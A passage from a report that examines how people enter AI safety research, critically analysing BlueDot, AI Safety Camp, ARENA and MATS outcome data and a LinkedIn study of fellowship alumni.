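Turner, Gates and Perez moved in the other direction. Turner was already doing a doctorate in AI when Bostrom's book persuaded him that safety was a serious problem. An interest in computational models of the mind led Gates to CHAI, and through CHAI to AI safety. Perez took up machine learning because he wanted to use his computing skills to do good. He moved towards safety only during his doctorate, particularly after he read a paper on using debate between AI systems to keep them safe.

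The other six Nonlinear interviewees are harder to classify. Bajgar read a popular article on AI as a student and decided that the technology would matter enormously, so he taught himself machine learning, though not safety. He began to worry about long-term effects only when IBM sent him to the big AI conferences and he saw how quickly the field was moving. Saunders and Kumar both read rationalist writing years before they worked on safety. Wentworth knew of the subject at college and then spent five years as a data scientist. People like these came across the ideas early, built technical skills for other reasons, and decided to work on safety last.

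Even people who already have useful skills can take a long time to commit to AI safety after first encountering it. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* is by a software developer who became interested in 2018 while working through an 80,000 Hours career guide, doubted that the work would be a good fit, and switched only in 2022. A commenter on Bergal's essay claims that many people, including some students, go from getting engaged to doing useful work in less than a year. The two accounts are compatible because people often get engaged long after they first encounter the field.

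### Memory, editing and the wish for a tidy story

Several of these stories exist in more than one version, and comparing the versions gives a rough test of their reliability. According to 80,000 Hours, Nanda was nearing the end of his maths degree at Cambridge and choosing between finance and a master's when he spoke to its advisers. They put him in touch with safety researchers, so he decided to spend a year on internships at safety groups. The page ends by inviting readers to book a call of their own.

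In his 2026 account, Nanda also credits the call, but places it in the second year of his three-year degree. He has spoken to 80,000 Hours three times, so the two accounts may describe different calls. He says he already knew some of the people he was introduced to but had lacked the initiative to contact them. When he graduated in 2020, the pandemic had made a master's unappealing, and he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before deciding that he was being too cautious. On his website, he writes that he tried finance and decided it "wasn't for me", which makes the decision sound less close than it does in the 2026 account.

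Accounts of Hobbhahn's doctorate also differ. Claude's summary says he paused it, while his CV, which seems to date from 2023, says he was still writing the thesis. Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* quotes him dating the doctorate to 2020–2023 but labels him a PhD student. Tailscale's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a speaker biography from a software company, says he holds the degree. He may have finished it in the meantime. A researcher who collected careers from public biographies would still record the doctorate as interrupted or completed depending on which page they found first.

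An early version of Kidd's Effective Altruism Forum biography dated his doctorate to 2022, while a later version gives 2017–2023. By the later dates, he was co-leading MATS before he had the degree. An interviewer on the podcast Into AI Safety thought, from what he could find, that Kidd had finished the doctorate and then gone straight to running the programme. Another podcast episode, BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* (2026), covers depression, long COVID and a doctorate he almost abandoned, none of which appears in Claude's summary. Bergal did not publish the original conversations, so a reader cannot tell whether Kidd or Claude left these things out.

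Where two versions exist, they agree on the main events and differ mostly in timing, difficulty and motive, so none of this suggests that anyone is making things up. Motive is the hardest to check. Claude's summary describes Hobbhahn's master's and doctorate as preparation for safety work, and he had certainly known about the subject since 2015. But his doctorate was on making a family of statistical methods fast and scalable, and someone who ended up in another branch of machine learning could have described the same degrees as preparation for that.

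Bergal also encouraged people to pick out turning points by asking for the most important or "counterfactual" influences, meaning those without which things would have gone differently. They answered with varying confidence. Hobbhahn says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Brewer guesses that her friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner, though she adds that this led to her first fellowship. Her more modest guess is probably closer to what most people can know about their own lives.

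### Accounts written along the way

In *My Journey Towards AI Safety Research* (2025), Luis Miguel Montoya, a physicist and data scientist, explains why he decided to move into interpretability and alignment. He wrote it at the start of the attempt, so he could not shape the story to fit the outcome. This makes the account good evidence of what he intended in June 2025, though it can't show whether the plan worked.

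*Research Without Permission* is a post by a woman who came across language models in her mid-thirties, after postpartum depression and the collapse of her career. She began developing research ideas without a doctorate or an institution, and no course or fellowship prompted her to start. She presents the post as a record of how those ideas changed through rejection and informal collaboration.

Eleni Angelou took up technical safety work in 2021 and later led an interpretability project group for a fellowship in the winter of 2025–26. In one version of her website, she explains that she studied machine learning, applied maths and programming in order to work on AI safety, so she is another researcher whose concern about safety came before her technical skills. In the version that mentions the fellowship, she says only that her interests expanded to technical work. That version leaves out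 the studying, much as other people's biographies leave out rejections and unfinished degrees.

People also describe rejection differently while it is still happening. *Not knowing how this ends*, written by someone applying for several kinds of altruistic work and not specifically for research, lists possible reasons for a run of rejections, from poor networking to competition, but the applicant cannot tell which is right. Kidd can describe his failed application as a useful step because he now runs MATS.

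Some attempts to enter the field fail, and *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes one. The writer got a first in philosophy at Oxford, worked as a software developer for about five years, and began to worry about AI when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Like many of the writers who did enter the field, this one studied maths independently, got to know researchers at a local AI institute and had career coaching from 80,000 Hours. The writer then took a master's in Canada, with a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, did a government internship, and wrote regular research summaries for a senior official.

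After graduating, the writer applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy and to every hiring organisation linked to the International AI Safety Report. None offered an interview. The writer gave up a year after the internship ended, still puzzled that officials and doctoral students had kept saying "wow, you sound super-qualified".

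## An introductory course whose participants were followed up

Following up everyone a programme accepted also captures people who try to enter the field and give up, like the Oxford philosophy graduate. BlueDot Impact did this for the second run of its AI alignment course, in 2022. The organisers received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. Roughly two years later, they tried to find out what all 342 were doing.

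BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports the outcome of the course. The full title of the LessWrong version, *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), includes the main result, that the share of people working on AI safety rose from 5 to 37 per cent.

### How BlueDot judged who was working on AI safety

The application form asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. BlueDot's staff used these answers to estimate that 18 of the 342 participants (5 per cent) already worked in the field. For the later count, they checked each person's LinkedIn profile, personal website and blog posts, where they could find them, for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They also sent former students a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were by then working on AI safety full-time or nearly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37 per cent, but 123 of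 342 is 36 per cent.

Staff of the organisation that ran the course made these judgements, and they published no rule for borderline cases. A doctoral student in interpretability, an office manager at a safety nonprofit and an Anthropic engineer who builds commercial products might each count or not, depending on who read the profile. BlueDot also doesn't separate research from other work, so probably well under 123 students became researchers.

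The method does avoid the common problem of a low response rate inflating the result. A former student who ignored the survey stayed among the 342 and counted as working in the field only if staff found other evidence of it. Staff may even have missed some people who do safety work but put little about themselves online.

BlueDot counts all 342 people who received offers as participants. In 2022 it had no reliable record of who attended the sessions or did the reading. The 36 per cent figure is therefore a fair guide to what became of people who were offered a place, but a less reliable one for those who finished the course.

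### The 20 and the 85

BlueDot divides the 105 newcomers by what they wrote on their application forms. Eighty-five already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or because they had no career plans.

So about four in five of the people who entered the field already wanted to do so before the first session. In the staged funnel, that decision comes after the introductory course. BlueDot says the course helped these people find useful roles sooner and do better in them, but doesn't estimate how much sooner.

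The 20 are the people most likely to have been persuaded by the course, and they make up 6 per cent of those offered a place. BlueDot compared their original plans with their survey answers and later careers, and concluded that most of them would not be working in AI safety without the course. At the end of its post, however, BlueDot says this of all 20. Even these students were already interested enough to apply for a course on alignment, and a student with no career plan is easier to persuade than one committed to medicine.

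How much prior intentions mattered depends on how many of the people who did not enter the field had wanted to. BlueDot could have counted them from its application forms, but published prior intentions only for those who entered the field. At the start, 324 of the 342 participants were outside it. If 250 of them wanted a safety career, then 34 per cent of that group got one, compared with 27 per cent of the rest, and prior intentions made little difference. If only 150 wanted one, the shares would be 57 and 11 per cent, and intentions mattered a great deal.

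### A growing number of jobs

The field was also hiring throughout this period. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. That may overstate the growth, because working backwards from 1,100 using McAleese's yearly growth rates gives a figure closer to 570 for 2022. Even at this slower rate, employers added roughly 300 posts between early 2022 and the middle of 2024.

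Someone who wanted a safety job therefore had a better chance of finding one in January 2024 than in January 2022, with or without a course. This applies most obviously to the 85, who were already trying to enter the field. It may also apply to some of the 20, who could have come across the subject again as it grew. A before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the extra jobs.

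If the estimate of 300 is about right, 105 newcomers from one course would account for about a third of the field's growth. Such a large share is another sign that BlueDot counts more kinds of work than McAleese does.

The follow-up covers only applicants who were offered places. BlueDot could have compared them with the 108 who received no offer, since it had their CVs too. If 25 per cent of those 108 had also entered the field by 2024, the course would look much less important than if 2 per cent had. The comparison would be rough, because BlueDot presumably turned down the applicants it thought least promising.

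### What newcomers said they lacked in 2021

A year before the course, AI Safety Support, a group that advised people trying to enter the field, ran a survey asking what was holding them back. It distributed the survey as widely as it could, and most respondents had never dealt with the group before. Based on when the answers arrived, the organiser estimated that half came from viewers of Rob Miles's YouTube videos. Many respondents were therefore at the very beginning of the path into the field, and nobody had selected them for promise.

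The organiser left before she could analyse the results. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* later compared the answers of people in industry with those of people in academia. 89 people from industry and 31 from academia said what would help them, while 38 from industry and 27 from academia said what information they were missing.

The academics more often asked for reading lists, overviews of the field, and ideas for problems or projects. People in industry were more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to show employers their skills. They also worried more about funding, which surprised the analyst. One likely reason is that a doctoral student with a stipend can sometimes change topic and keep her income, whereas a software engineer usually has to leave a job.

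An introductory course meets the academics' requests fairly directly, since it consists largely of a reading list and people to discuss it with. It is less useful to an engineer who already understands the problem and needs a salary. The samples are small and the two groups aren't clearly separated, but the answers suggest that newcomers don't all need the same next step.

Some respondents asked for things that already existed. Commenting on the analysis, the organiser recalled that "a substantial fraction" had done so, somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent, which is too wide a range to be much use as a measurement. AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*, which began as an email to participants, shows that respondents wanted a reading list, online lessons with quizzes, a job board, and a chance to do research with someone more experienced. The group could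 point them to AI Safety Camp for the research, and to a set of online lessons that still worked although the project behind them had run out of money.

Other requests were harder to meet. One respondent wanted "decent pay, job security, and to see the results of my work". AI Safety Support replied that junior researchers generally did not get job security. It advised anyone who wanted financial security to pursue a well-paid career elsewhere and save money to fund their own research later or pay another researcher. Another respondent thought economics had a lot to offer but could see no openings. The group agreed, and suggested that people from such fields find their own research questions.

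Those answers date from before most of today's courses and fellowships existed. In a separate survey of the AGI Safety Fundamentals courses, also covered in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, 61 people were asked what they would do next. The great majority planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship, and many also mentioned more reading or a further degree. Only two said they would seek funding. These were intentions, but they suggest that people finished the course expecting to apply to an organisation, and that few planned to work alone on a grant.

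### Newer follow-ups

In 2022, BlueDot's course consisted of a fixed list of readings and a few open-ended questions, and staff sent last-minute messages to find discussion leaders. BlueDot has since rebuilt its teaching. It now employs teaching fellows who each lead several groups, records attendance, and disbands groups that too few people attend. BlueDot expects its present courses to do more good than the old one, which may be true, but the 2022 figures are not evidence of it.

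BlueDot now claims on its website that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of what programmes publish about their results, objects that this claim is made without a definition of an impactful role, a denominator or a method. The 25 per cent can't be compared with the 36 per cent, which concerned everyone offered a place and covered about two years.

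Two other numbers suggest a lower rate. BlueDot advertises more than 10,000 alumni, and 80,000 Hours counts nearly 1,000 in full-time safety roles, which is less than one in ten. Many of the 10,000 finished recently and have had little time to change jobs, and the larger courses may attract more people who only want to understand the subject. The 36 per cent therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that someone taking a course in 2026 will get a job in the field.

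AI Safety Camp, whose participants do a research project in small teams, paid the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. For the assessment, Holton and Yagudin traced 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety beforehand and at least one piece afterwards, not counting the camp project and anything that grew out of it. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field and might have come to safety anyway. That left eight people, or 8 per cent of those traced, whom the camp had plausibly steered towards safety research. One of them, Fabien Roger, went on to Redwood Research.

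The 8 per cent is close to the 6 per cent whom BlueDot's course may have persuaded. Both figures depend on someone's judgement of what participants would otherwise have done. The two programmes also measured different things, and counting publications misses engineers and policy staff who do safety work without publishing. In both cases, though, only a small minority of participants seem to have changed direction.

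Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps, and about a tenth of them (24 people) replied. Four respondents (17 per cent) called the camp pivotal in getting them into alignment research, twice the share that tracing had suggested. If none of the people who didn't reply felt the same way, the true figure would be 1.6 per cent. Holton settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent. The assessment states openly that Arb's two directors had attended the camp and that the camp's organisers could comment on a draft.

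ARENA is a five-week bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work. It gets survey answers from everyone who finishes, but it collects them on the last day, which is very early for a follow-up. The table shows what participants in its three most recent rounds reported.

| Round | Applications | Finished | Full-time safety job confirmed | In hiring processes, applying or planning to apply |
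|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | none reported | 28 |
| May–June 2026 | about 570 | 26 | 6 | 19 |

ARENA's count for the autumn 2025 round includes offers to continue in safety work as well as offers to begin it, and one person appears in both of the last two columns. After the January round, ARENA linked one of the four hiring processes under way directly to the bootcamp. ARENA acknowledges that all six people with jobs in the summer round had secured them before it started, although two others had entered hiring processes as a result of attending. A survey taken on the last day cannot show whether the people still applying succeeded.

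Some of the summer participants also took the stages in an unexpected order, using a course to fill a gap in their skills after they had entered the field. Eight of the 26 came from AI safety work or fellowships, and some had recently finished another programme. Twelve had or were working towards doctorates, in subjects that included epidemiology and particle physics. ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level programme, and it accepts a far smaller share of applicants than BlueDot did in 2022. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of fellowship alumni, likewise reports seven links between ARENA and MATS and nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, regardless of which programme people did first.

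## MATS applicants, fellows and alumni, 2022 to 2026

MATS comes later in the path into AI safety research than BlueDot's course or ARENA. It has records on both rejected and accepted applicants, and it has surveyed its alumni at least twice. These records and surveys show a good deal about who applies, who is accepted, and what they do afterwards.

A MATS fellow works on a research project in a "stream" supervised by one or more mentors. The summer 2026 programme lasted twelve weeks and offered each fellow a research manager and $12,000 for computing. The shorter autumn round began on 28 September and is the first autumn programme since MATS decided to run three a year. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for another six to twelve months of funded research, known as the extension.

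Until recently, mentors chose their own fellows. Applicants to the summer 2025 programme filled in a general form and then applied to particular mentors, who each reviewed the applications independently. MATS told applicants that their answers to the mentor's questions and their earlier research would count most. MATS added some central review for winter 2026 and centralised the early stages completely for summer 2026, though the streams still made the final choice.

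MATS places have become much harder to get. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, for its first programme with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 per cent of first-stage applicants, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. It now tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4 to 7 per cent.

### An unsigned analysis of selection

Most of the detail about applicants comes from MATS (2026), a collection of 31 short analyses covering five programmes, from summer 2024 to summer 2026. It is dated 10 May 2026, names no author, and is not hosted on MATS's own website. It uses application forms, mentors' ratings and alumni survey answers to recommend changes to the selection of autumn 2026 fellows. Whoever wrote it probably worked for MATS or had MATS's permission to use these records.

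One passage in the analysis calls the labelling of referees a "Sanyu-side" step. The MATS staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes a programme manager of that name who runs applications. He may have written the analysis, but the phrase sounds more like a colleague describing his part of the work. Notes about "project memory" and automated tests suggest that an AI coding assistant did much of the calculation and perhaps some of the writing.

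MATS does not appear to have endorsed the analysis publicly, so it makes sense to read it as an internal working document. Its tables deserve more trust than its commentary, which contradicts them several times. But the tables also disagree with each other. One lists 638 applicants who reached the last stage on the empirical track (experiments on AI models), while others list 791, with no explanation for the difference.

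### The summer 2026 round

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and about 90 per cent passed. A language model then graded the remaining applications against set criteria, and about 60 per cent of them went no further. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the streams, which ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 (5.7 per cent of all applicants) and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

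| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Many applicants chose several tracks, and the table counts each applicant, and any offer they received, under every track they chose. Someone who selected "empirical" and "policy and strategy" and joined an interpretability stream would appear among the 17 policy offers. The table therefore shows strong interest in governance research, but not how many governance researchers MATS accepted.

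On the empirical track, research skills made up half of an applicant's grade, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The research mark was reduced by 15 per cent if the applicant's experience was in an area adjacent to the streams they wanted, and by 40 per cent if it was in a distant one. A physicist whose research counted as distant would therefore get a final grade 20 per cent lower than a machine-learning researcher whose experience matched the stream and whose marks were otherwise the same. People from other fields could still get in, but this rule lowered their grades at the stage that removed the most applicants.

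Applicants could get around the central grade, for example through the separate process Nanda uses to select his fellows. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, 14 of the people he was training failed the central grading, but streams still ranked 57 per cent of them, mostly through his process.

Applications may have levelled off by summer 2026, although the selection analysis counts 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026 (before removing duplicates), a rise of about half. The 2025 count probably leaves out people who dropped out or failed along the way. Mentors rated 106 fellows from summer 2025, about 7 per cent of 1,454, which matches the acceptance rate among people who completed every stage. If the same 106 were 4.3 per cent of first-stage applicants, there were nearly 2,500 such applicants in 2025, slightly more than in 2026, and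 the chance of an offer rose a little in 2026.

### Degrees, career stage and gender

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' education for the five programmes.

| Programme | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% |
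| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% |

In the first four rows, the doctoral share rises from 20 to 28 per cent and the bachelor's share falls, which contradicts the commentary's description of a slow trend towards applicants with fewer formal qualifications. Only the doctoral share of 8 per cent for summer 2026 fits that description, but that row adds up to 75 per cent, so a quarter of the applicants are missing. If most of them belonged in the doctoral column, the share would be around 30 per cent and the rise would have continued. The 8 per cent figure is almost certainly the result of an error in processing the new application form.

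Those degree figures cover applicants; the best figures for participants come from MATS's 2024 survey of alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 respondents, 40 per cent had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40 per cent a master's and 20 per cent a PhD. MATS clearly does not require a PhD, but the 20 per cent understates how many fellows come from doctoral programmes, because several respondents described themselves as being in the middle of a doctorate and would count under the degree they already had.

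MATS does not seem to have published applicants' ages. Its advice page mentions undergraduates, doctoral students, early-career to senior engineers, and policymakers moving into technical work, but without numbers for any group. Without ages or years of work experience, the MATS data can't show whether people enter the field early in life, as the funnel would suggest.

Among applicants who gave their gender, the share who were women rose steadily from 24 per cent in winter 2024–25 to 31 per cent in summer 2026. These percentages come from the counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and leave out about four in ten applicants, so the true shares could differ. The gender imbalance was larger among alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey.

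Women and men did about equally well in selection. Over the four programmes, 7.8 per cent of female applicants and 8.2 per cent of male applicants were good enough for at least one mentor. Women did slightly better in two programmes and slightly worse in the other two. So most of the gender imbalance among fellows seems to arise before people apply.

### Whether earlier involvement helps

The funnel suggests that people who have already taken a course or worked on a safety project should do better when they apply for a fellowship. MATS's advice also suggests this, since it recommends programmes such as SPAR and ARENA, though it describes earlier safety experience as helpful but not required.

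A fault in the summer 2026 form makes this harder to test. Applicants who ticked "research program" saw follow-up questions about courses, and those who ticked "structured course" saw questions about research programmes. MATS therefore has no reliable count of how many applicants had taken BlueDot's course or attended ARENA. It does know how many kinds of involvement each applicant ticked and, for just over half of applicants, how long they had been involved.

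MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests how well these answers predict whether a stream ranked an applicant. Given one applicant whom a stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked, guessing at random would identify the ranked applicant 50 per cent of the time. Using the number of kinds of involvement would raise this to about 53 per cent, and using the length of involvement to about 60 per cent. For empirical applicants, using the overall grade would raise it to 82 per cent, partly because that grade determined which applicants reached the streams.

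The weak result for the number of kinds doesn't show that earlier programmes are useless, because someone who ticked one box might have spent a year at a research institute, while someone who ticked three might have joined a reading group, taken a short course and attended a weekend event. The figures are also a little uncertain. In this analysis, the count would be right 52 per cent of the time among the 791 people at the last stage, but MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* gives 57 per cent for a group of the same size.

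Applicants also ordered a set of AI risks, and MATS scored how closely each order matched its own reference list. Streams ranked 15 per cent of the applicants in the top fifth on this score and 4 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. Applicants could learn to think about risks as MATS does through reading or friends in the field, as well as through a course. Familiarity with the field's ideas therefore seems to help more than the number of programmes on a CV.

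References were an even better predictor of whether streams ranked an applicant. Each applicant could name two referees, and 250 people named at least one from an AI safety organisation. Streams ranked 19.6 per cent of those 250, compared with 7.2 per cent of everyone else, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* A referee at a safety organisation has usually worked with the applicant or supervised them, so the reference suggests more serious involvement than a list of courses does.

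Even so, 140 of the 189 people whom streams ranked (74 per cent) named no referee who already worked in the field. Academics in AI and machine learning were much more common as referees. Many of the 140 had probably still taken a course or joined a student group.

### Applying again and taking part twice

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Streams ranked 15.2 per cent of these returning applicants (86 people) and 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants (102 people), according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Returning applicants therefore made up almost half of those ranked.

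The commentary attributes most of this advantage to the early stages and describes the gap as much narrower among those who reached the streams. Its figures for that last stage are 25.9 per cent for returning applicants and 14.6 per cent for first-time applicants. The ratio between the groups falls from about 2.4 to 1.8, but the gap grows from 9 to 11 percentage points. Mentors apparently preferred returning applicants too, whether or not they knew who had applied before.

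Some of those people may have improved between attempts by doing research, taking a course or learning to write a better application. People who came close the first time were probably also more willing to try again. The form did not record which earlier round someone had applied to or how far they got, so the two explanations can't be separated. Either way, many people who received an offer from MATS had been rejected by it before.

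The returning applicants also include an unknown number of former fellows, since they had all applied before. MATS staff have said that about 10 per cent of each cohort had already done MATS, which for summer 2026 would mean about 13 of the 126 people with offers. The selection analysis can't confirm this figure because the form had no separate answer for former fellows.

One respondent to the 2024 survey had attended MATS in 2023, gained machine-learning skills at ARENA afterwards, and hoped to do MATS again. The respondent would have preferred to wait until 2024 to attend if having attended before counted against a new application. This path differs from a strict funnel, in which people do ARENA before MATS and do MATS only once.

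Selection was also a poor guide to how well fellows did once they arrived. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from fellows' applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the differences in their mentors' later ratings in three programmes. (The commentary gives "less than 25 per cent" for every programme.) Scores on CodeSignal, a timed coding test, helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings.

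Each of these comparisons covers fewer than 70 people, and only successful applicants received ratings. If everyone who gets in scores well on the coding test, small differences in their scores may predict little, even though the test would separate them from people who can't program. The results suggest that applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff differ less than the word "rejected" implies, but they give no reason to choose fellows at random.

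### The 2024 alumni survey

MATS surveyed alumni of its programmes from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023 about their careers. The 72 responses represented a 46 per cent response rate, which implies about 157 alumni in total. Of the respondents, 78 per cent were doing alignment research in some form. About 35 people (49 per cent) were working or interning on alignment or control, and 21 (29 per cent) were researching independently.

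An independent researcher may have a generous grant or be living on savings while applying for jobs. One respondent had been applying for suitable safety positions "for years now" and found short-term grants too stressful. Others had returned to a doctorate, and one was a postdoc in another subject who thought about alignment in their spare time. The 78 per cent is therefore a fair estimate of how many respondents were still doing the research, but at most about half had a job in the field, counting interns.

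Of the 72 respondents, 54 per cent had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 per cent had accepted an offer. If everyone who got past the first round gave details, about 25 respondents had accepted an offer.

After MATS, some alumni joined programs that the funnel places before it. One was doing an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk. At least one thought MATS had drawn them into technical research that might not suit them, and another left feeling out of place in the field and less interested in it. These are single comments, but they suggest that a fellowship can also help people decide to leave.

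The survey originally reported five alumni working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). MATS later removed two who had not completed one of the relevant programmes. According to MATS, two of the remaining three were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains new models from scratch, and one of those two also worked on alignment.

### The extension and publications

In spring 2024, 36 fellows took part in the extension. MATS contacted them about five months later and found 61 per cent working full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent doing some safety-related work. A third were doing independent research, about the same share as among the earlier alumni, even though these fellows had won a place on the extension.

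The share of fellows who continue has apparently risen a lot since then. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* lists alumni by the last phase they took part in. By those counts, about 44 per cent of the summer 2024 fellows went on to the extension, as did 63 per cent of the next group and 78 per cent of the summer 2025 fellows. The lists may be incomplete, but the last figure is close to MATS's own figure of about three-quarters.

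The same lists show that fellows who did the extension published more. Of the summer 2024 fellows, 94 per cent of those who continued had at least one publication, compared with 62 per cent of those who left after the main programme. The extension gave them more time to finish papers, but MATS presumably also preferred fellows whose projects were going well, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the extra time.

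Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. These ratings don't establish whether fellows were getting better, because the mentors also changed and may have judged fellows against each other.

### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The only detailed account of the results, in the unsigned selection analysis, covers 106 of the respondents and warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. Some of its results need more caution than this warning suggests.

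According to its table, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. Yet the commentary says that connections and a stronger CV "dominate the list" and that people named skills less often. Combining the CV, connections and references would support that claim better, since together they received 75 mentions, though anyone who named all three would count three times. Skills were the most frequently named single benefit, which is consistent with the 2024 survey, in which 49 per cent of alumni who discussed their job applications mentioned improved skills and 38 per cent mentioned "legible career capital", or achievements that employers can easily recognise.

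The figures on employers are harder to believe. Adding up the rows gives 101 of the 106 respondents (95 per cent) at an AI safety organisation and 86 (81 per cent) at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI. The categories overlap, since a member of Anthropic's safety team could reasonably belong in both. But 86 people would be nearly as many as the 90 technical safety staff McAleese counted at all the AI companies on his list. All 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension also appear under "frontier lab", although they had only just finished the main programme. The category may have included any connection with a company, such as a mentor who worked there. The commentary gives a different range for safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more.

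Missing answers count as "no". This would lower the employment figures, so it can't explain why they are high. It also affects the results on funding and publications. Among the 20 people whose last phase was the winter 2024–25 extension, 30 per cent had reportedly received funding after MATS, but some of the others may have skipped the question. The survey is therefore better evidence of what alumni valued about MATS than of where they worked.

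### The claim for 446 fellows

In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS says it has supported 446 fellows over four years. It says about 80 per cent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10 per cent, which would be about 45 people, have co-founded AI safety startups such as Apollo Research and Timaeus.

The announcement gives no method for either figure. The 80 per cent is close to the 78 per cent in the 2024 survey, but it may or may not include independent researchers. It may also count fellows on the extension as working in the field while MATS pays them, and with 75 fellows on the latest extension, including them could affect the percentage. The 10 per cent for founders is easier to check in principle, because the names of company and nonprofit founders are public. However, not every co-founder does research, and some of the organisations may since have closed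 or changed direction.

Mentors had more modest expectations after an earlier programme, in winter 2023–24. MATS reported that they thought 41 per cent of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year, and that 16 per cent could found a new safety organisation. The 41 and 80 per cent figures could both be right, because a fellow can work in AI safety without joining a team.

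None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done without MATS. Kidd has discussed admitting some fellows at random and comparing their careers with those of the applicants who missed out. Streams also ranked the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list, so an easier but less rigorous option would be for MATS to find out what those who never received a place are doing a year later.

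## Fellowship alumni traced through LinkedIn

MATS's records cover only its own alumni, so they reveal little about how people move between programmes. Christopher Clay, a maths student at Bristol, went through LinkedIn by hand and collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships. He compiled them during a summer research project, apparently in 2025, and published the results as *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*

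Clay chose fellowships that he considered "late-stage", meaning that a fellow could plausibly go straight into a job. Most offer research: MATS, GovAI, ERA in Cambridge, Pivotal, Apart, PIBBSS (which recruits academics from other disciplines) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The other two mainly offer placements, Talos Network in policy and Tarbell in journalism. These two account for about an eighth of the profiles, so the dataset includes some people who were never researchers.

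It covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, whom Clay estimates to be a third to a half of all alumni. That would put the total at roughly 1,300 to 1,900. The programmes' own numbers are consistent with his estimate. He found 218 people from MATS, about half of the 446 fellows it claims. He found 84 from ERA, which would be at most 42 per cent of the more than 200 that ERA's *Alumni outcomes* counts. ERA's total may include fellows who worked on nuclear or climate risk, as some did in its early years.

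### Before and after

Of the 647 people, 80 (12.4 per cent) had done another fellowship before the one Clay studied, and 72 (11.1 per cent) did one afterwards. In all, 139 people (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other. Since 80 and 72 add up to 152, at least 13 people did fellowships both before and after, for a total of three or more each.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another before | Another after | At least one other |
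|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% | 25.4% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% | 21.2% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% | 4.8% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |

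ERA alumni were twice as likely to have done another fellowship after ERA as before it, and Clay describes ERA as a "feeder" for other programmes. This surprised him because he considers it about as prestigious and competitive as most of the others. For MATS the proportions are reversed, which he attributes to its reputation as one of the most prestigious fellowships.

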